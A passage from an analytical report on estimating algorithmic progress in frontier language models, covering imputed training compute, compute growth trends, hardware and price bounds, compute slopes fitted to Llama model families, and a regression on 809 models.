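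That makes the calculation circular when it is used to estimate software gains. Suppose, as in the invented example in the first section, that a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a capability index. A reference model trained with 1e25 FLOP scores 130, and a year later a closed model scores 140. The 10-point gain corresponds to 100x more effective compute, so imputation puts the closed model's training compute at 1e27 FLOP, which is also 100x the reference model's. A monitor who divides the gain in effective compute by the growth in training compute gets a software gain of 1x, or no progress.

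The answer would be the same if the developer had used 5e25 FLOP, in which case the true gain would be 20x. Assuming better methods does not help, because the estimated gain then equals whatever efficiency gain the analyst assumed. If the analyst assumes that the closed model was four times as efficient as the reference model, imputation gives 2.5e26 FLOP and the subtraction gives a software gain of exactly 4x.

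For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. This is a sensible way to get plausible compute figures, but it assumes most of what a monitor would want to find out about a model's efficiency. Epoch AI says that users should exclude imputed figures from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can filter these figures out.

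Imputed figures can still be useful for other questions. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere. Its database lacked estimates for some important models, so the researchers imputed the compute of 11 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept these figures out of the main database because they were more speculative than most. The researchers found that compute had grown 4.8x a year outside China and 2.9x in China since late 2021, and adding the 11 models did not noticeably change the results. Leaving out such prominent models would arguably have been worse than imputing their compute, since the question was about compute and not about what compute achieves.

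But a monitor who takes the growth rate from a study like this one reintroduces the imputed models. This probably matters little here, because they hardly affected the trend. It would matter much more in a small sample of recent closed models. For example, if half the models in an average have imputed compute and so show a gain of 1x, and the other half show 20x, the geometric mean is about 4.5x. Estimates that combine benchmark scores with some knowledge of the developer's chips are also partly circular, and so is the common guess that a model must have been enormous because it is so good.

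### Confidence grades

Epoch AI attaches one of three grades to its estimates, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Grade | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | The developer reports the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | within 10x | A further detail is ambiguous, such as the arithmetic format |
| Speculative | within 31x | Training time and hardware are themselves estimates |

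Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, because the duration and hardware of its training come from secondhand reports. Other closed models whose developers disclose neither typically get the same grade. For a Speculative estimate of 1e26 FLOP, the interval runs from about 3e24 to 3e27, so the top is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

The grade may make a compute estimate look less certain than it is, because it describes the most uncertain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size). A model with a reasonable compute figure is still graded Speculative if its parameter count is a wild guess. A monitor who needs an error range for compute should work one out from the underlying evidence. For Astra's compute, Likely seems fairer than the Confident grade that the hardware table might suggest. The table's figures lie within about 3x of their midpoint, but they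 all assume exactly 100,000 GPUs working from start to finish.

### How fast frontier training compute grows

For monitoring algorithmic progress, the growth rate of training compute matters more than its level. If every estimate were three times too high, the estimated growth rate would be the same. Random errors also partly cancel across many models, so the trend is much better known than the compute of any one closed model.

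Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year (90% interval 4x to 6x) since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The trend covers the five largest models at any time. In May 2024, Epoch AI had recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth, and its researchers had earlier found about 4x a year for notable models from 2010 to 2022.

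The growth in spending is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in training compute of 5.2x a year. This is only a modest check, since estimates of training cost tend to start from the same chip counts as estimates of compute.

Estimates of compute growth also depend on which models are included and how the trend is fitted. In its comparison with China, Epoch AI estimated that training compute outside China grew 4.8x a year based on the ten largest models at any time, but 4.2x based on the single largest since late 2021. Allowing the trend to change in December 2019 gave 4.3x. For a given rise in effective compute, a monitor who assumes that training compute grew 4x instead of 6x will estimate a software gain 1.5 times as large.

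Only a few models determine the two ends of the trend. GPT-3, trained with 3e23 FLOP, is near the beginning. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained with about 5e26 FLOP and released in July 2025. A line through just those two models rises by 4.2x a year.

No well-documented estimate of training compute seems to exist for any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. That list may have been slightly out of date, because the largest data centre it gave had the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than half that of the largest in Epoch AI's newer dashboard. OpenAI announced Astra without giving its training compute, size or run length. Projections can't replace estimates for individual models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute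 thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026, but it extended investment trends rather than observing the models.

The 5x figure is an average since 2020, and nobody outside the companies can confirm it for the past year. If compute had kept growing at 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by Astra's release. Astra's estimated range starts below Grok 4 and ends slightly above that trend. Frontier compute could therefore have stayed flat for over a year or grown slightly faster than 5x a year.

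The trend is even less reliable for a single developer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that extending the pattern of earlier GPT models would have put GPT-5 at 1e27 FLOP. But GPT-5 likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Growth in training compute may also slow soon. Longer runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Without the 1.4x a year from longer runs, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year if everything else kept growing at the same pace, though developers could make up for it with more chips. A monitor who kept assuming 5x would subtract too much for compute and underestimate software progress.

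### Data centres, power and fleets

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, which give an idea of their power supply. It also has a formula for the power that a training cluster draws, which a monitor can turn round to estimate the number of chips:

chips = site power ÷ (1.08 × 1.82 × power per chip)

The factor of 1.08 accounts for cooling and other losses in the building, and the factor of 1.82 accounts for the rest of the server hardware. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1.4 kilowatts with this overhead, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 73,000 of them.

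This limits the compute available for a training run at a single site. The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Using all of it to train one model for nine months at 50% utilisation would take about 1.7e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run confined to one known site is unlikely to have exceeded that. But this limit is about 35 times Grok 4's compute, and a developer could exceed it by training across several sites. Data centres are also not always used by their owners. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

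A company's total computing capacity gives an even looser upper bound on a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The central estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are 1.58 million and 1.19 million. These figures include chips used to serve users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The rest went to research and development, where most of the compute in 2024 was used for experiments rather than for training the final models. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

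Growth in capacity is also a poor proxy for growth in training compute. OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, but in that time it followed GPT-4.5 with a model that probably took less compute to train.

### Spending

A developer's compute budget has the same weakness as its total capacity. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% utilisation, 1e27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough for about 36 such runs. OpenAI could therefore afford a run of that size, but so could several of its competitors.

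Company accounts can narrow the estimate a little. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending on compute when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released one quarter later. With enough such comparisons, a monitor could estimate what share of a research budget normally goes into final training runs, though applying that share to a much larger American company would still be guesswork. Revenue is a less direct guide to training compute. Epoch AI's August 2026 newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* covers the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which indicates how much they might be able to invest but not how much compute they used for a particular run.

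### Prices, speed and leaks

A model's price gives a rough upper limit on its size. Reading one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra. At the H100 costs assumed above, $10 buys about 7e18 FLOP, enough to run a million tokens through a model with 3.6 trillion active parameters. If Astra were larger, OpenAI would lose money on every input token. The true number may be far lower, since a 70% profit margin would reduce it to about 1.1 trillion. Newer chips, which do more computation per dollar, would raise the limit.

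Generation speed depends on model size because the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory at each step. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, stored at one byte each, the chips must read a terabyte per step. Eight chips that each read 8 terabytes per second could do this at most 64 times a second. But outsiders don't know how many chips share the work, and some systems produce several tokens per step. The same model can also be sold at different speeds. OpenAI offers Astra in a fast mode, at up to twice the speed and twice the price.

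Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as active parameters, so even a perfect estimate of active parameters would not be enough to calculate it. A model with 1 trillion active parameters takes 1.2e26 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens and 6e26 on 100 trillion. Developers often train a small model on more tokens than usual to make it cheap to run, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean low training compute.

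Of these clues, only leaks can supply the missing numbers directly, and the estimate for GPT-4 depends on them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a leak is accurate, or whether it describes the model the company released, but they can check whether it is plausible given the hardware. If a rumour gave Astra 200 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, training would take 1.2e25 FLOP. 100,000 of these GPUs could do that in about a day and a half at 40% utilisation, so the rumour could hardly describe the largest training run in OpenAI's history.

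## Subtracting the effect of compute from the frontier trend

A monitor who knows how fast capability scores and training compute are rising still needs the compute slope, k, to work out how much of the rise compute explains. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate k from existing models and then use it to calculate the software gain. They assume that a model's capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute F:

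C = k × log F + b

The logarithm is natural, so k is the capability a model gains when its compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold increase adds 2.3 times as much. The other term, b, covers everything besides compute that makes a model more capable, mostly better algorithms and data. If a newer model is as capable as an older one but has a higher b, it needed less compute by a factor of exp(Δb / k), where Δb is the difference between their b values.

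The procedure has four steps:

1. Find families of models that one developer trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. In each family, fit a line through capability against log compute. The slope is that family's k, and the average over the families serves as k from here on.
2. For every model with a compute estimate, calculate b = C − k × log F.
3. Fit a line through b against release date for the models at the frontier. Its slope is the yearly rise in b.
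4. Convert that rise into a yearly factor, exp(Δb / k).

Grok 4 and GPT-5 illustrate the second step. Grok 4 scores 2.51 on the WinoGrande scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's training compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's. With their average k of 0.168, five times as much compute should add 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units. GPT-5's b is therefore 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 higher than Grok 4's, which means its methods are about 11 times as efficient. The two models came out about a month apart, so most of that gap must come from differences between the developers or errors in the compute estimates, which is why a trend through many models is much more reliable than a comparison of two.

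Errors in compute estimates cause errors in b. A tenfold error, which Epoch AI's "Likely" grade allows, shifts b by 0.39 units, more than b normally gains in a year. Random errors partly cancel when the trend line is fitted, but if outsiders miss a larger share of the compute each year, b will seem to rise faster than it does.

### Why k has to come from families

Fitting a single slope of capability against compute across all available models would overstate the effect of compute, though it would be much easier. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope would include some of the gain from better methods. Subtracting the effect of compute based on this slope would then underestimate the software gain.

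Suppose, as an extreme case, that the data contained only record-setting models, with compute growing at exactly 5x a year and capability at 0.55 units a year. Plotted against the natural log of compute, capability would lie on a single line with a slope of 0.55 / ln 5 = 0.34. Using that slope as k would attribute the entire rise to compute and none to algorithms, however much algorithms had actually improved.

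Real data are less extreme because they include small new models and large old ones. Ho and colleagues got a k of 0.22 when they took the slope across all models with compute estimates. This gives a software gain of 2.7x a year, compared with 6x in their family-based estimate. The pooled k has a fairly narrow 95% interval, 0.19 to 0.24, because it uses many more models, but that interval doesn't account for the bias.

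Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should reflect compute alone. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides good evidence that capability within a family is close to linear in log compute. Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark results for 77 open models in 21 families and looked for a few underlying dimensions that explained the scores. The first dimension, which works as a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. It rose linearly with log compute in each family with a consistent training recipe, with an R² above 0.9, even in families that specialise in code or in many languages.

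However, Ruan and colleagues' equation gives each model family its own slope and starting point. Ho and colleagues average the slopes into one k and assume that better methods raise the line without changing its slope. If slopes differ between developers, an average from a few families may be wrong for other developers.

### What the Llama families give

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all open-weight models from Meta, with four models in each.

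| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Software gain at the capability frontier (95% interval) | Software gain at the frontier of algorithmic quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x (6x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x (3x to 6x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x (20x to 40x) |

With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the capability frontier, so the central estimate is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also express the result as the gain from better methods at fixed training compute, which is about 0.3 capability units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

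With a lower k, the monitor subtracts less for compute, which leaves a larger rise in b. Because k is also in an exponent, even rounding affects the result. For Llama 3.1, the rounded figures in the table give 28x, while the published result, calculated from unrounded figures, is 20x.

The capability frontier consists of the models that had the highest C when they came out. The table's last column instead uses the frontier of algorithmic quality, which consists of the models that had the highest b when they came out, regardless of how capable they were. The central estimate along this frontier is higher, at about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

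A developer can set a capability record with mediocre methods and an enormous training run. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 as examples, and says it is widely believed that their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithmic efficiency. Models like these lower b on the capability frontier but don't reach the quality frontier. The 9x figure may therefore be closer to how fast the best methods improve. But it is also more sensitive to bad data, because if outsiders underestimate a model's compute, its b comes out too high and the model is more likely to count as part of the quality frontier.

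Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far higher than the other two. They kept the family in because, as far as they know, Meta didn't distil the small Llama 3.1 models. Distillation could have explained the result by making the small models unusually good for their compute, which would flatten the slope and inflate the software gain. Without Llama 3.1, the average k would be 0.19 and the estimates would be around 4x to 5x.

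A bigger concern is that these slopes come from twelve open models by one company, but a monitor has to apply them to closed models by other companies. Outsiders can't check whether the slopes are similar, because they would need the training compute for several sizes of a closed model with the same recipe, and the smaller closed models are often distilled anyway. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which has a k of 0.15, and the central estimate changed only slightly, to about 5x. This is some evidence that the result isn't peculiar to Meta, but Qwen 2.5 is also an open family from before reasoning models became common.

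### A shortcut from two trends

Calculating b requires a compute estimate for each model, and there are hardly any good ones for the newest closed models. A monitor can instead use the trend in capability and the trend in compute, without knowing either number for any single model. This is the formula from the first section, rewritten to give the factor directly:

software gain = exp(yearly rise in C / k) / growth of training compute

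algorithmic share = 1 − k × ln(growth of training compute) / yearly rise in C

The best available score rose by 0.55 units a year, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5x a year. With k = 0.168, effective compute grew by exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26x a year. Dividing by 5 leaves a software gain of 5.3x a year. Compute growth accounts for 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 of the 0.55 units, so the remaining 51% is algorithmic. Here is the same arithmetic for each of the Llama slopes.

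| Source of k | k | Growth of effective compute | Software gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3.1x | 41% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21x | 4.2x | 47% |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 26x | 5.3x | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 20x | 65% |

These figures are all estimates based on the assumptions that the Llama slopes apply to closed models, that the straight line continues to the largest training runs, and that the training compute of models setting capability records grew 5x a year over the same period. They also depend on the whole rise in scores being real and resulting from training.

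The shortcut's 5.3x is close to the full procedure's 6x, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since they use the same capability scores and the same k. Their agreement does suggest that 5x is a reasonable figure for compute growth among these models, and the Llama table provides a way to check it. For a fixed set of models, the rise in b equals the rise in capability minus k times the growth in log compute. Between the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 rows, k falls by 0.08 and the rise in b increases by 0.14, which implies that log compute grew by 1.75 a year, or roughly 6x growth in compute. Because the table's values are rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 4x to 8x.

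The software gain is larger if compute has grown more slowly than 5x a year. Anson Ho observes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. In a year when capability rose by 0.55 units, the software gain was 13x if compute only doubled and 26x if it didn't grow.

The estimate also depends on the period. The index of Ho and colleagues rose by 0.352 units a year before the break in April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If k and compute growth stay the same, the software gain is 1.6x a year in the earlier period and 12x in the later one. Capability growth roughly doubled, but the software gain rose more than sevenfold because the contribution of compute is held fixed and all of the additional growth is attributed to better methods. The method is therefore poor at detecting whether algorithmic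 progress has sped up. Even a modest bend in the capability trend, which may come from a new type of training or a different mix of benchmarks, produces a large change in the estimated software gain.

Anyone using the Epoch Capabilities Index should fit k on the edition they are using instead of converting the Llama slopes from the paper's scale.

### The same subtraction with time horizons

The shortcut also works with time horizons. In the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, each unit of capability adds 3.69 to the logarithm of the horizon. When compute grows by a factor of e, capability rises by 0.168 units, so the log horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. This number is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute: 1% more compute gives a horizon about 0.62% longer, and ten times as much compute gives one about four times as long. The software gain is then

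software gain = (yearly growth of the horizon)^(1 / 0.62) / growth of training compute

METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series since 2019 and every 88.6 days for models since 2024. The middle row below uses a doubling time of four months, roughly the pace that the capability index implies. All three rows assume that compute grows 5x a year.

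| Doubling time | Yearly growth of the horizon | Software gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.6x | 1.6x | 23% |
| 4 months | 8x | 5.7x | 52% |
| 88.6 days | 17x | 20x | 65% |

These are again worked examples. The result in the middle row was bound to be close to the index's 5.3x, because the four-month pace comes from the same index through the same conversion. Only the other two rows contain information about horizons, and they differ by a factor of 12 purely because of the starting date.

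The first row is probably too low. It uses one elasticity for the whole period since 2019, but Ho and colleagues based their main analysis on data from 2023 onwards, when models were already much larger. The last row is probably too high because it covers the period in which developers introduced reasoning models. These models use more compute while answering, which the formula doesn't include, and the elasticity comes from model families that don't reason in this way.

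*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) estimates the elasticity directly by plotting time horizon against training compute for models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Most of the 30 data points use horizons inferred from benchmark scores. The researchers also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would. With a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation.

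The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the small models far more data than is efficient for their size. Those models could have reached the same prediction error with less compute. The researchers used a standard scaling law to calculate the least compute that would have produced each model's error, and plotted the horizons against that instead. The fit improved to 95%, with an elasticity of 0.454.

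This estimate is well below 0.62, mostly because of the choice of model families. An elasticity of 0.454 corresponds to a k of 0.123 on the capability index, very close to the 0.12 that Ho and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 and a little below their 0.15 for Qwen 2.5. The 0.62 figure depends on the two older Llama families. The two papers therefore roughly agree about the models they have in common, but a monitor still has to decide which families are the best guide to closed models.

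Whitfill and colleagues estimated the software gain of 3.5x a year mentioned in the first section by combining this elasticity with the trends for all non-Chinese models that had both a METR horizon and a compute estimate. In the table above, replacing 0.62 with 0.454 raises the first row from 1.6x to 3.4x, so their low elasticity and the slow long-run trend together explain most of the result. The same replacement raises the four-month row to about 20x and the last row to over 100x, so their 3.5x should not be read as an estimate for recent models.

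### If research also depends on compute

Everything so far treats software progress as something that happens at its own pace while developers separately buy more chips. Whitfill and colleagues drop that assumption when they use their model to forecast. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the model makes this experimental compute, E, the only input to algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

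A is the factor by which algorithms multiply the effect of training compute, and β and λ are positive constants. As A grows, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments, so steady progress requires E to keep growing. In the long run, the growth rate of A approaches λ/β times that of E. If developers also split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of their total research compute.

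The two views give the same estimate of past progress, since Whitfill and colleagues used the ordinary subtraction to get their 3.5x. Their predictions differ if compute growth slows. Suppose its growth rate halves, from 5x to 2.2x a year. If software kept improving at 5.3x regardless, capability would rise by 0.41 units a year, down by a quarter from 0.55. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the annual gain would halve to about 0.28. If compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by 0.28 units a year under the independent view, while in their model progress would slow and eventually stop. An algorithmic share of 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of the progress would continue without compute growth.

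The researchers applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Research also depends on people, but Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion barely changed when they added human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had predicted a milder slowdown, with companies partly making up for limits on compute by investing more in algorithms.

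The theory also starts from the observation that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which looks less secure now. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that both had been growing 3x to 4x a year, and that horizons then sped up in 2024 and 2025 although compute costs did not rise any faster. It concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had thought, because companies can find new approaches, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that use only a fraction of their training compute.

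METR found similar evidence in an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results, which METR published in November 2026. Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Whitfill and colleagues had said their model would stop applying if AI labour could drive progress without more compute. METR's findings could be an early sign of that, although they don't rule out that Anthropic's experimental compute also grew faster.

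They are also a hard test for the shortcut. If the earlier pace was 0.55 units a year and training compute kept growing 5x a year, then at 1.9 times that pace, with k = 0.168, the formula gives a software gain of about 100x a year. The two ends of METR's interval give 27x and 1,900x. Methods may well have improved very quickly, but it is more likely that a k from older, non-reasoning models no longer fits than that software became a thousand times as efficient in one year. An outsider with only the two trends can't tell these explanations apart. METR could see Anthropic's internal records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

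## Estimating software gains from many models at once

The estimates in the previous section depend on a compute slope from a handful of model families. An analyst can instead use hundreds of models to estimate the effect of compute and the software gain together, with a regression that separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer on a model's score. The analyst can also do without a slope by tracking how fast the least training compute used to reach each level of capability falls over time. The largest published regression gives a gain of about 3.5x a year, while the second method produced the 60x a year quoted in the first section.

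### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with scores adjusted for random guessing. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

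The left-hand side is the log-odds of the model's score, y. Using log-odds straightens the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark results. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 88% has log-odds of about 2. The coefficient β plays the same role as the compute slope k. Each release period has its own δ, which captures progress shared by all developers, and each major developer has its own ν. The remaining term, ε, includes everything else, such as the model's own efficiency and any errors in the data.

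The sample has three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The earliest is the baseline, so its δ is zero. To turn a later δ into a compute factor M, ask how much extra compute would have raised the log-odds by the same amount:

β × log₁₀(M) = δ, so M = 10^(δ/β)

With β = 0.789 and δ = 0.692 for the last period, M is 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in the baseline period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11x. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so these gains are roughly 3.5x and 4.4x a year.

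The 7.5x estimate is uncertain. The slope has a standard error of 0.192, and varying the slope across its 95% interval while keeping δ fixed gives gains from 4x to 47x. The regression also shows rapid shared progress up to early 2024 and none afterwards, since δ is 0.702 for the middle period, slightly higher than for the last.

The choice of models matters even more. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on ten major developers, and then on the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models. Their published coefficients imply the following gains:

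| Sample | Models | β | δ, last period | Gain over the window | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5x | 3.5x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51x | 11x |

The estimates in the middle two rows are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The last row is closest to what someone monitoring closed models wants to know, and it has the highest gain, largely because its slope is so low. The low slope may be a real feature of large models, or it may partly reflect random errors in the compute estimates, which flatten a regression slope and so raise the estimated software gain. Compute estimates are least reliable for large closed models.

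The sample of 809 is also less informative than its size suggests. Most of the data come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. On that leaderboard, 770 entries derive from 211 base models, and each entry gets its base model's number of training tokens.

### Shared and private methods

The regression's 7.5x estimate covers only improvements that developers have in common. If one company improves its methods and keeps them secret, the gain ends up in that company's ν or in ε. Someone monitoring closed models wants to count those gains too, so 7.5x is probably too low for that use.

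Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as much. But the estimates for the companies with the most capable closed models are so imprecise that they are almost useless. OpenAI's coefficient corresponds to a factor of about 10, but its 95% interval runs from 0.2x to roughly 550x with the slope held fixed.

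Models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and on MATH Level 5 it is 186 times as efficient. Some of this spread reflects real differences, such as fine-tuning for particular subjects. The rest is error, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look inefficient.

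Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across the full sample, while shared progress explains between 3% and 10%, depending on which models are included. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so differences in compute would dominate the variation even if everyone's methods were improving quickly. The small share explained by shared progress therefore doesn't mean that software improves slowly.

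In their Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues ran a simpler regression that predicted their capability index from only log compute and release date. They estimated a software gain of about 20x a year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Because the regression has no developer terms, the date coefficient also reflects the arrival of more efficient developers. Their data also include reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out. Like the 2024 study, this regression has trouble separating the effect of better methods from that of growing compute.

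### How much of the frontier is compute?

The abstract of the "secret sauce" paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. The underlying figures are 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the baseline period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the final period. These are shares of each model's score, not of the improvement between the two models, so they can't be compared with the algorithmic share used in earlier sections.

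An appendix breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while effects specific to each model subtracted 1.3. By this estimate, compute explains more than the entire rise, and software's net contribution was slightly negative.

That result depends on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is hard to believe. Mertens and colleagues report a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4e27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 430,000 H100 chips nine months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of only about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If its capacity grew steadily from then on, it reached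 430,000 around the time GPT-4.5 was released, but the run would have needed all of that capacity for nine months beforehand.

According to the data appendix, the researchers took parameter and token counts for 16 models, mostly large closed ones, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. They say they knew of no other source for these models and that the figures are very uncertain.

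A lower figure for GPT-4.5 changes the breakdown considerably. With the regression's slope, a rise of 2.54 in log-odds corresponds to 10^(2.54/0.789), or about 1,660 times as much effective compute. Dividing by the growth in training compute gives the software gain:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the rise due to compute | Software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP (as published) | 5,000x | 115% | 0.3x |
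| 5e26 FLOP (same as Grok 4) | 630x | 87% | 2.6x |
| 2e26 FLOP | 250x | 75% | 6.6x |
| 1e26 FLOP | 130x | 65% | 13x |

The last three rows are assumptions, although a commenter on Scher's analysis used 2e26 for GPT-4.5. Compute still accounts for most of the rise in every row, so the paper's broad conclusion about this pair of models holds, but the idea that software contributed nothing does not. The calculation also keeps the slope fixed. Correcting all 16 models would probably make the slope steeper and move some of the gain back to compute.

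An inflated compute figure would also explain the odd contribution of −1.3 from the models' own effects. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, relative to how Llama 2 70B compared with Meta's other models. If GPT-4.5's compute were overestimated 20-fold, that error would account for about 1.0 of the 1.3.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and concluded that scaling was still the dominant source of frontier progress. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. But the published figures for this check are inconsistent. The contributions add up to 1.2, the total printed beneath them is 2.5, and the two scores imply a rise of 1.84. The paper also puts DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later version of the same model. This is likely because the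 researchers counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones.

With the published compute figure, 81% of DeepSeek V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B comes from increased compute. With Epoch AI's figure for the later version, compute grew less than fivefold and accounts for 29% of the improvement, while software accounts for a gain of about 45x. This check was meant to avoid relying on guesses about closed models, but the result still depends on one compute figure.

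The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the researchers had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. This is reasonable, but it removes a major change in methods from the end of the period. When the researchers added the models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

### The cheapest model at each level

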